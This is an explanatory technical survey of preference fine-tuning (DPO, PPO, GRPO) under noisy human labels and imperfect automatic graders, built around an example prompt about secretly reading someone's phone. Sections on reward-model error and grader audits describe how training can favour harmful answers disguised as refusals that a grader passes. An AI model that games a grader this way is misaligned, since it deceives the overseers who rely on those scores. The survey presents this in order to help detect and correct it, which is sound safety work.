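# Stability of fine-tuning with noisy preference and reward signals

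## How models are fine-tuned on preferences and rewards, and what stable means

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then usually train it to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Preference fine-tuning comes next, and adjusts the model using judgements about which of two responses is better or whether a response passes or fails. People supply some of these judgements. The rest come from a reward model, a second network that predicts what people would prefer, or from an automatic grader, such as a suite of unit tests or another language model with a rubric.

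All of these sources are sometimes wrong. Random errors slow training and make the result more variable, though a lower learning rate or some averaging can reduce the variability. Systematic errors move the point training converges to, so longer or smoother training only brings the model closer to the wrong point.

Suppose a user asks a model how to read the messages on someone else's phone without the owner knowing. The model has only two possible responses, a refusal and a harmful answer with working instructions. Before preference training, it refuses 40% of the time. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The 40/60 split is the reference policy, against which they measure later changes.

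### From preference labels to a target policy

Most methods share one assumption about how people choose, the Bradley-Terry model. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and an annotator who compares two responses picks the first with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

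If the refusal has a reward 2 higher than the harmful answer, annotators choose it 88% of the time. This model assumes that human choice is somewhat random, and more so when two responses are close in value, so the other 12% of labels are not errors under the model. This randomness also makes it possible to estimate the size of the gap. If every annotator always chose the refusal, any sufficiently large gap would fit the data.

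A reward model learns from such comparisons by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. This loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, so a reward score has no absolute meaning.

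The next step is to train the policy toward high reward without letting it stray too far from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The usual objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses from the trained policy, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is zero when the two policies coincide, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. This objective has an exact solution. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves it with a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to one: at the maximum, $r(x,y)-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ must take the same value for every response, and exponentiating gives

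$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one.

For the phone prompt, the reference odds of refusal are 40 to 60, or 0.67. A reward gap of 2 with $\beta=1$ multiplies them by $e^2$, which gives odds of 4.9 and a refusal rate of 83%. The rate is 97% with $\beta=0.5$ and 52% with $\beta=4$. So even with a perfect reward, the optimal policy under this objective depends on the reference and on $\beta$, and it never refuses every time. A real model has far too many possible responses to compute $Z(x)$, and Zhao treats the formula as an idealised calculation that explains what practical algorithms approximate.

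### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses that formula to avoid a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues take logarithms and solve for the reward. With $h_\pi(y)=\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ as shorthand for the log-ratio between a policy $\pi$ and the reference policy, the result is

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,h_{\pi^*}(y)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

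The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, and in that difference the intractable $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the probabilities that the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, gives to the two responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_{\pi_\theta}(y_w)-\beta\,h_{\pi_\theta}(y_l)\big).$$

The quantity in brackets is the implicit reward gap. Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs where the rejected response has the higher implicit reward.

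A fixed point is a policy at which the expected update is zero. Suppose the implicit gap on the phone prompt has reached 2. A label for the refusal then has weight $\sigma(-2)=0.12$, and a label for the harmful answer has weight $\sigma(2)=0.88$. If 88% of labels favour the refusal and 12% favour the harmful answer, the two pushes cancel on average. At $\beta=1$, the refusal rate at this point is again 83%. A drawback of this weighting is that once the policy ranks the pair correctly by this margin, a mislabelled copy pulls about seven times as hard as a correctly labelled one.

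### The online loop: PPO and GRPO

DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, whereas reinforcement learning methods generate new responses from the current policy and score them throughout training. Two algorithms dominate the literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, often as large as the policy, to predict each response's reward, then updates the policy according to how far the actual reward is above or below the prediction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, compares responses with one another instead of using a second network.

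1. Sample a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt from the current policy.
2. Score each response with a reward model or a grader, giving $r_1,\dots,r_G$.
3. Subtract the group mean and divide by the group standard deviation, which gives each response its advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

4. Raise the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lower the rest.

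Both algorithms clip the ratio of new to old token probabilities, which discourages large policy changes from a single batch. The usual form of PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at every token, while GRPO adds it to the loss. The *DeepSeekMath* run used 64 responses per question and a KL coefficient of 0.04.

Suppose a group of eight responses to the phone prompt contains three refusals, scored 1, and five harmful answers, scored 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each refusal gets an advantage of +1.29 and each harmful answer gets −0.77. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that when $k$ of $G$ responses pass, the update equals $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ times the difference between the average gradient directions of passing and failing responses. That multiplier is the group's standard deviation, which is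 largest when passes and failures are evenly split and zero when all responses get the same score.

The division in the third step is contested. Subtracting the mean is harmless, since it matches the standard unbiased baseline (the average of the other responses) up to a constant factor. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective, because it gives more weight to prompts whose responses get similar rewards. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out. For a group of seven refusals and one harmful answer, the multiplier is about two thirds of its maximum under GRPO and less than half of its maximum under Dr. GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that removing the division also gives less weight to questions with only a few correct answers, which may be the most useful for training. In safety training, a developer probably doesn't want to play down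 a prompt that produces one harmful answer in eight.

### Where noise enters

Random label flips are the mildest case. An annotator misreads the screen or clicks the wrong button with the same probability $\varepsilon$, the flip rate, on every prompt. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the share of labels for the refusal drops from 88% to 80%. A method that ignores the flips infers a reward gap of 1.4 instead of 2, and the optimum at $\beta=1$ drops from 83% refusals to 73%. The flips move the optimum toward the reference policy but don't change which response has the higher inferred reward. The shrinkage depends on the true gap as well as on $\varepsilon$. At the same flip rate, a gap of 4 would be inferred as about 2. If the developer knows the flip rate, corrected DPO losses can undo the effect on average.

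Systematic label errors depend on the response's content or on who judges it. Suppose annotators like detailed answers and the harmful answer is the more detailed one. If this preference changes the apparent gap from 2 to −2, the same formula gives 8% refusals, and collecting ten times as many labels from the same annotators would only make the 8% estimate more precise. Zhao adds that some disagreement is not error. Annotators differ in expertise and values, and a flip rate describes such differences poorly. On the phone prompt, for example, one annotator may picture a stalker and another the parent of a small child.

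Reward-model error can appear even when every label is right, because the labels cover only some responses. The example could include a third response that opens like a refusal and then gives the instructions "for educational purposes". If no annotator compared it with another response, the reward model has to extrapolate and may give it the same score as a refusal. Training then makes this response more common. Zhao describes this as a form of distribution shift, since optimisation itself moves the policy away from the responses that people labelled.

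A grader that returns pass or fail has two error rates, one for passing bad responses (false positives) and one for failing good ones (false negatives). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) deliberately adds false positives at a rate of 0.1 and false negatives at a rate of 0.2. Youden's index $J$ combines the two rates. It is the rate at which the grader passes good responses minus the rate at which it passes bad ones, which here is $0.8-0.1=0.7$. A perfect grader has $J=1$ and a coin toss has $J=0$. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that the expected difference in GRPO advantage between a good and a bad response is $J$ divided by the standard deviation of the reward. Training with a grader that has uniform errors and a positive $J$ therefore still favors good responses on average.

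Sampling noise would remain even with a flawless grader. A policy that refuses 40% of the time produces 3.2 refusals in a group of eight on average, but one step may sample two and the next five, so the updates differ. If every response in a group gets the same grade, the group gives no update. Bay and Yearick give the probability of this as $p^G+(1-p)^G$ for a group of $G$ responses from a policy that passes with probability $p$. On the phone prompt, that is under 2% at the start of training and 66% once the policy refuses 95% of the time, so the last few harmful answers are the slowest to train away. On a set of about 216,000 maths problems with recorded solve rates, they calculate that 44% of groups of eight would have identical grades. Larger groups reduce this noise.

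### Four meanings of stable

People call a training run stable when it has any of four properties, which can come apart.

- Training settles at all: the policy approaches a fixed point and its average behaviour stops changing.
- It settles at the intended policy, the one that correct labels or rewards would have produced.
- The last iterate, meaning the weights at the final step, lies close to the fixed point.
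- Repeated runs with other random seeds end in about the same place.

The most dangerous combination is a run that settles at the wrong policy. Rad and colleagues derive an equation for the average course of GRPO on one prompt, where $p$ is now the probability of a bad response, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the reward:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

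The equation leaves out clipping and the KL penalty. It has fixed points at $p=0$ and $p=1$, and the sign of $J$ determines which one attracts. Suppose a grader passes 60% of harmful answers on the phone prompt and 50% of refusals, so $J=-0.1$. In the average behaviour that the equation describes, refusals then die out from any mixed starting point, whatever the seed. The developer's charts would show the average reward climbing from 0.56 to 0.60 and levelling off, as in a healthy run. In Rad and colleagues' experiments on Python tasks with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

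At exactly $J=0$ the expected update is zero everywhere, so every policy is a fixed point, but the policy does not tend to return to any of them after it moves away. Individual updates are still nonzero because the grader rewards responses at random. The policy therefore drifts, and two runs with different seeds can be expected to end with different policies.

DPO can also fail to settle when the labels are nearly consistent because, as Zhao notes, its loss can keep widening the margin between two responses. If the phone prompt has a single label, in favour of the refusal, every increase in the margin lowers the loss. Training moves the policy toward 100% refusals, past the 83% that is optimal under the KL-penalised objective, until the developer stops it. The developer may want these refusals, but if that label were flipped, training would move the policy just as steadily toward the harmful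 answer.

The last iterate can miss a good fixed point. With a constant learning rate, sampling noise keeps perturbing the policy, and the spread that remains no matter how long training runs is called the noise floor. If the policy at the fixed point refuses 83% of the time, the final checkpoint might refuse 79% of the time and the one before it 86%.

Researchers can check agreement between seeds more directly than any other property, and the results vary. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on ordinary instruction data, five times per setting, changing only the seed. They counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. All the settings made the models more harmful on average, but by differing amounts. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.73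 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Some of that gap may come from the test, because part of it sampled responses randomly. The study used supervised fine-tuning, so it shows that seeds can affect safety behaviour, but not that they do so in preference training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) removed the randomness in responses by decoding deterministically, and found that the variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that papers usually report as their error bar.

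Other repeated runs agree closely. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained code models by reinforcement learning with three seeds per setting. The standard deviation in the share of problems solved on the first attempt was at most about half a percentage point at 32 billion parameters and roughly 0.7 to 1 point at 7 billion. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three near-copies of a reinforcement learning run on an 8-billion-parameter model scored between 20.2% and 21.8% on the main task set, although those runs also differed in small settings such as the learning rate. Both studies report average success over many tasks, which can hold steady from run to run even when individual prompts switch between success and failure. A developer who cares about the phone prompt therefore has to test it and similar prompts on every run.

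## Measuring the noise before training

A developer who collects preference labels has no answer key to check them against. They can still estimate the flip rate by having two people label the same pairs. Suppose each annotator picks the wrong response with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate $a$ determines the flip rate:

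$$a=(1-\varepsilon)^2+\varepsilon^2, \qquad \varepsilon=\frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

Agreement on 75% of pairs implies a flip rate of 14.6%, and agreement on 90% implies 5.3%. A flip rate of 85.4% would also produce 75% agreement, because two annotators who are usually wrong can agree as often as two who are usually right. To rule out the higher rate, the developer has to assume that annotators do better than chance.

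### What the estimate assumes

The formula assumes that each pair has one correct label, that annotators are equally reliable, and that their errors are independent.

Unequal reliability does little harm. If one annotator errs on 5% of pairs and another on 25%, they agree on 72.5%, and the formula gives 16.5% instead of the true average of 15%. With a third annotator, the developer can estimate each person's rate. Write $c_{ij}=2a_{ij}-1$ for annotators $i$ and $j$. Under the other two assumptions $c_{ij}=(1-2\varepsilon_i)(1-2\varepsilon_j)$, so

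$$(1-2\varepsilon_1)^2=\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}.$$

Agreement rates of 81.5%, 72.5% and 67.5% between the three pairs of annotators, for example, give individual flip rates of 5%, 15% and 25%.

Shared errors are more serious because they don't lower agreement. Suppose a tenth of the pairs contain a long, confident, wrong answer that misleads every annotator, and annotators also misclick on 5% of all pairs. They still agree on 90.5% of pairs, so the formula gives an error rate of 5%, although 14% of the labels are wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) hypothesizes that stress or distress could push many raters' labels in the same direction, but doesn't demonstrate it.

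Genuine disagreement instead makes the estimated flip rate too high. Suppose 70% of annotators sincerely prefer a refusal on the phone prompt, while 30% picture a worried parent and prefer an answer. Two annotators then agree 58% of the time, and the formula gives a flip rate of 30%, though nobody has made a mistake. *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell) uses the term "hidden context" for information like this, which affects the feedback but is missing from the training data.

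Even under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators can disagree without any flips, which conflicts with the idea of one correct label. With a reward gap of 2 and no flips, annotators choose the refusal 88% of the time. Two of them agree 79% of the time, so the formula gives a flip rate of 12% when the true rate is zero. Adding a true flip rate of 10% lowers agreement to 69% and raises the estimate to 20%. If the developer then corrected the labels for a 20% flip rate, every annotator would choose the refusal in the corrected data, which no finite reward gap can fit. The estimate is therefore better read as an upper bound on the rate of random flips than as the rate itself, and it doesn't count errors that annotators share.

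Asking the same annotators twice helps to distinguish real disagreement from carelessness. If annotators split 70/30 because they really disagree, both groups would repeat their answers, whereas careless annotators would not do so consistently.

### Agreement in real data

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measured how consistently raters agreed with themselves and with one another, though they were rating how similar two responses were, not which they preferred. When raters saw a pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed, no rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. Different raters agreed much less. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.37 for overall similarity. Most of that disagreement probably comes from different standards rather than carelessness.

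Preferences can be less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared responses and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, which corresponds to a flip rate of 20%. Agreement was 74% when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", which correspond to flip rates of about 15% and 29%. Full reversals may be rarer, because some of these changes may have been moves to "about the same", which the study did not count as agreement. The sample is also small, so the overall flip rate could plausibly be anywhere between 12% and 31%. Still, close pairs seem to produce more flips, which a single global rate hides. *When Human Preferences Flip*, by Xu, Ye and colleagues, proposes a loss in which the flip probability depends on the example.

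Ties make studies harder to compare. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people comparing research ideas gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, which is too low for the two-option formula, since it has no solution below 50%. They took opposite sides in only 10% of cases. In the other disagreements, one person preferred an idea and the other called a tie.

For older datasets, *RLTHF* (2025) used a reward model instead of repeated labels. After training on all the human labels, the model's rankings contradicted 25% of them in HH-RLHF, a set of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, and 20% in TL;DR, a set of summaries. Flipping those labels before DPO produced better models, so the flips probably corrected more labels than they made wrong. But these percentages aren't flip rates either. Even a perfect reward model would contradict 12% of honest labels at a reward gap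 of 2, and a model that has learned a bias the annotators share won't contradict the labels that bias made wrong. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that 20% to 40% of preference pairs may be corrupted or inconsistent. If 40% were a uniform flip rate, two annotators would agree 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Do inconsistent raters change the harm labels?

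Annotators may also have no preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer because the task requires it. They examined PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses from 1 to 100, and found 44 cases where someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored the same ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference and that in 14 the annotator had formed one on the spot. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show how common the problem is.

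For harm, Ghafouri and colleagues used ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated each of 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). They compared each rater's scores for prompts that make the same request in different words. For two prompts about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48 and 49. For two prompts about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, 24% did so, and the averages were 80 and 65. Averaging over many raters mostly cancels the errors on the app prompts, but one wording of the reactor request would look less harmful however many people rated it.

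The paper's main result is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, the researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. They divided the variance of a person's ratings within a theme by the variance of random sets of that person's ratings. They then simulated panels of five raters, comparing panels drawn from everyone with panels drawn from the more consistent or less consistent half. A prompt counted as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50.

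The appendix doesn't support the headline figure as stated. It reports that, across 150 prompts, 17 labels (11.3%) flipped when only the more consistent half of raters voted and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the headline may combine both comparisons. If so, removing inconsistent raters flips about one label in nine rather than nearly one in five.

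Even the lower figure is hard to interpret. The inconsistency measure doesn't use repeated ratings, so a careful rater who distinguishes mild from severe prompts within a theme gets a higher variance than one who rates them all near 100. This could partly explain why the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. PluriHarms also contains many borderline prompts by design, where a small shift is enough to cross the threshold. Without known correct labels, nobody can tell whether the flipped labels are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. The simulation does show that the choice of raters can move harm labels in a consistent direction.

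They recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. On a job of 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each, 5% repeats add $250. Twenty repeats can identify someone who answers almost at random, but they give only a rough estimate of the flip rate. For an annotator who gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats, the estimate is 11%, with a range of roughly 6% to 18% at one standard error either way.

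### Estimating labels and reliability together

Annotators who often disagree with reliable colleagues probably deserve less weight. Dawid and Skene published an algorithm based on this idea in 1979, and two recent methods apply it to preference training. Both use expectation-maximisation, which uses estimates of the annotators' reliability to calculate how likely each label is to be correct, then uses those probabilities to update the reliability estimates, and repeats.

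RE-PO, the method of Cao and colleagues, uses the policy in training as a second opinion on every label.

1. Compute $p$, the probability of the observed label under the policy's implicit rewards.
2. Combine it with the annotator's estimated reliability $\eta$ to get the probability that the label is correct:

$$w=\frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta+(1-p)(1-\eta)}.$$

3. Train on the pair with weight $w$ on the label as given and weight $1-w$ on the opposite label.
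4. Move $\eta$ a little toward the average $w$ of that annotator's labels in the batch.

Suppose an annotator with $\eta=0.9$ labels the harmful answer on the phone prompt as better, while the policy's implicit gap favours the refusal by 2. Then $p=0.12$ and $w=0.55$, and the label's gradient is about half as large as under ordinary DPO. At a gap of 4, it is an eighth as large.

The main test was AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares a system's answers with reference answers. With DPO, RE-PO raised the length-controlled win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 40.8% to 44.1% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This win rate adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers. The data for these runs did not identify annotators, so RE-PO treated all labels as coming from one person. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators,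 the Llama model improved from 36.7% to 41.1%.

The gains depend on the settings. Starting $\eta$ at 0.99 or 0.75 instead of 0.9 lowered the Mistral result from 35.5% to about 31%. Label smoothing, a simpler technique that treats every label as slightly uncertain, beat RE-PO in some comparisons. Cao and colleagues also checked that $\eta$ tracks label noise they had added, and proved that it converges to the true reliability if the model is perfectly calibrated. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give wrong labels high confidence. Errors shared by most annotators could have the same effect during training. If most annotators favour the detailed harmful answer, the policy learns to favour it too, and the annotators who chose the refusal get low reliability scores.

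*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) infers the labels from the votes alone, before training. Its method, RGPO, therefore needs several annotators per pair. RGPO estimates how often each annotator votes for A, B or a tie, given each possible true answer. It then labels each pair with the most probable answer and discards the pairs labelled as ties. On MultiPref, RGPO labelled 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple vote counting.

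RGPO also weights the remaining pairs by how much reliable annotators agree. With five equally reliable annotators, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51. Without the reliability model, these weights raised the Llama model's length-controlled win rate only from 35.6% to 35.8%. Inferring the labels without the weights gave 37.5%, and the full method gave 38.3%.

Most of the other comparisons also favoured RGPO, but a few scores fell. For example, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DPO on MultiPref dropped from 78.2% to 77.1% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The second dataset, HelpSteer2, has no annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues used the position of each annotation instead. The reliability scores can also be misleading, since most of the very low ones belonged to people who had labelled only a few pairs.

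Both papers measure success by win rates for general answer quality, so neither shows that reliability weighting makes a model safer. Like RE-PO, RGPO is vulnerable to errors that many annotators share, because it infers annotators' reliability from their agreement with each other. An expert who was the only one to notice a danger would therefore appear unreliable.

### Auditing a grader

An automatic grader needs a comparison with careful human judgements. The simplest audit takes $n_g$ good responses and $n_b$ bad ones, runs the grader on all of them, and counts how many it accepts. If the acceptance rates are $t$ for good responses and $f$ for bad ones, then

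$$\hat J=t-f, \qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{n_g}+\frac{f(1-f)}{n_b}}.$$

If the grader accepts 90 of 100 good responses and 20 of 100 bad ones, $J$ is 0.70, with a standard error of 0.05 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.60 to 0.80.

The number of bad responses usually limits how precisely $J$ can be estimated. If 5% of the policy's responses are bad, a random sample of 200 contains about ten of them, and the standard error rises to 0.13. A weak grader needs an even larger audit, because the sign of $J$ determines which way training moves. If the grader accepts 55% of good responses and 45% of bad ones, it takes about 400 of each to tell reliably whether $J$ is positive, and 100 of each is too few.

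Measuring the consistency of LLM judges can't replace comparing their judgements with people's. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two LLM judges agreed with each other 82% of the time but with people only about 64% of the time. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) found that an LLM annotator reproduced its own judgements more closely than people reproduced theirs, but cautions that a model can repeat the same bias on every run.

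The human labels need checking as well. If a tenth of the audit labels are random flips and the sample is balanced, a true $J$ of 0.70 appears as 0.56. If the people and the grader make the same mistakes, the audit overstates $J$. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measured agreement among its nine human raters before comparing two LLM judges with them. The raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.97, so large gaps between the judges and the raters were unlikely to come from human noise. Answer keys can also be wrong, as happens in maths and SQL datasets.

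A grader can score well overall and still fail on one topic. Suppose 20 of the good responses and 20 of the bad ones in the first audit concern privacy, and the grader accepts 10 of the good ones and 12 of the bad ones. On the other topics it accepts all 80 good responses and 8 of the 80 bad ones. The totals are still 90 and 20, and $J$ is still 0.70 overall, but $J$ is 0.90 on the other topics and −0.10 on privacy. Training would then tend to make responses to the phone prompt worse while the average improved. With only 20 responses of each type, the standard error on privacy is 0.16, so the developer would need about 200 of each to be fairly confident that $J$ is negative there.

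$J$ can also change during training even if the grader stays the same, because the policy's responses change. Suppose that at first 90% of the bad responses are plain instructions, which the grader accepts 12% of the time. The other 10% are instructions disguised as a refusal, which it accepts 92% of the time. The grader therefore accepts 20% of bad responses overall, as before. Training removes the plain instructions faster, since the grader usually rejects them. Once the disguised instructions make up half of the bad responses, the grader accepts 52% of bad responses and $J$ drops to 0.38. When they make up 90%, $J$ is 0.06.

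A developer therefore has to repeat the audit on fresh responses from later checkpoints. Each audit takes more human judgements as the policy improves, because bad responses become rarer. If only 2% of responses are bad, finding 100 of them takes about 5,000 judgements. Checking only the responses that the grader rejects would take fewer, but it would miss most of the disguised answers, because the grader accepts them.

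## Choosing a preference loss when some labels are flipped

Ordinary DPO does not account for flipped labels. Two common alternatives do, using an estimated flip rate. Conservative DPO (cDPO) limits how strongly the policy can prefer a response, while robust DPO (rDPO) pushes the preference further than the labels alone would.

### What DPO learns from flipped labels

Suppose an annotator prefers the refusal on the phone prompt with probability $p$, and the recorded label then flips with probability $\varepsilon$. A label names the refusal if the annotator preferred it and the label survived, or if the annotator preferred the harmful answer and the label flipped. The observed preference is therefore

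$$\tilde p=(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)=(1-2\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon.$$

With $p=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, $\tilde p=0.74$. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where the margin $m$ is the implicit reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses. With unlimited labels, DPO converges to $\sigma(m)=\tilde p$. The margin therefore drops from $\ln(0.9/0.1)=2.20$ to $\ln(0.74/0.26)=1.05$, and at $\beta=1$ the refusal rate drops from 86% to 65%.

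Margins shrink more for strong preferences than for weak ones. At this flip rate, no margin can exceed $\ln 4=1.39$, however strong the preference, because at least a fifth of the labels favor the wrong response. Lowering $\beta$ lets the policy move further for the same margin, but the $\beta$ that corrects the phone prompt would move the policy too far on close pairs and not far enough on the clearest ones.

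The order of the two responses survives, since

$$\tilde p-\tfrac12=(1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right),$$

and the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is positive whenever the flip rate is below one half. This has to hold locally, for each kind of prompt. A dataset with an average flip rate of 20% could have a rate of 60% on a tenth of its prompts and about 16% on the rest. If the phone prompt is in that tenth, the observed preference is 0.42 and the margin is −0.32. DPO then lowers the refusal rate from 40% to 33%, although 90% of annotators preferred the refusal.

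IPO and SLiC, two relatives of DPO, respond differently to flipped labels. IPO penalises the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target, while SLiC uses a hinge loss that is zero once the margin reaches 1. When these losses are averaged over unlimited labels, random flips shrink every IPO margin by the same factor, $1-2\varepsilon$, and leave the SLiC margin at 1. But the SLiC margin doesn't reflect the strength of a preference, so it is the same for majorities of 55% and 95%.

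### Three ways to use the flip rate

A developer who knows the flip rate can write it into the probability of the observed label. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start from this noisy-label loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{noisy}}=-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big].$$

Moving the logarithm inside the sum gives an upper bound on it, which is the conservative loss. Chowdhury and colleagues credit cDPO to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell:

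$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}}=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m).$$

It treats every label as $1-\varepsilon$ of a vote for the chosen response and $\varepsilon$ of a vote for the other, which is the label smoothing of the previous section. Their own loss, rDPO, subtracts the second term instead of adding it and rescales the result:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

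The subtraction makes the loss unbiased. Call the ordinary DPO loss on the correct label $L_+$ and on the flipped label $L_-$. A label is correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so the expected rDPO loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L_+-\varepsilon L_-}{1-2\varepsilon}+\varepsilon\,\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L_--\varepsilon L_+}{1-2\varepsilon}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,L_+=L_+.$$

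The $L_-$ terms cancel, and what remains is the loss that clean labels would have given.

The identity $-\log\sigma(-m)=-\log\sigma(m)+m$ makes the comparison with DPO simpler:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\varepsilon m,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

At $\varepsilon=0.2$, cDPO adds 0.2 to the DPO loss for each unit of margin, and rDPO subtracts 0.33. The table gives the results for the phone prompt with $p=0.9$ and $\beta=1$.

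| Loss | Margin with unlimited labels | Refusal rate | Margin with one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.05 | 65% | Grows ever more slowly |
| Noisy-label loss | 2.20 | 86% | Grows ever more slowly |
| cDPO | 0.59 | 55% | Stops at 1.39 |
| rDPO | 2.20 | 86% | Grows at a steady rate |

cDPO doesn't correct for flips when labels are plentiful. The flips have already shrunk the preference from 0.9 to 0.74, and the smoothing shrinks it again to 0.64. Chowdhury and colleagues object to the noisy-label loss because its expected value differs from that of the clean DPO loss. But its minimum is still correct when labels are plentiful, and the minimum determines the policy.

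### Finite data and the missing minimum

Preference datasets often have a single label per pair. If the model is flexible enough to set each pair's margin separately, training then minimises the loss on each pair independently, as in the last column of the table.

The cDPO loss has its minimum where $\sigma(m)=1-\varepsilon$, which at $\varepsilon=0.2$ is a margin of $\ln 4$, about 1.39, so training can settle at that margin for each pair. The rDPO loss has no minimum and falls without bound as the margin grows. At the same $\varepsilon$, it is 0.69 at a margin of 0, −1.66 at 5 and −3.33 at 10.

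DPO has no finite minimum on a single label either, but its gradient approaches zero as the margin grows. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the weight on an rDPO gradient is the DPO weight plus $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so at $\varepsilon=0.2$ it never falls below one third. If the margin starts at zero and each step increases it by 0.1 times the weight for the loss being used, then after 300 steps it is about 3.3 under DPO and 11.2 under rDPO.

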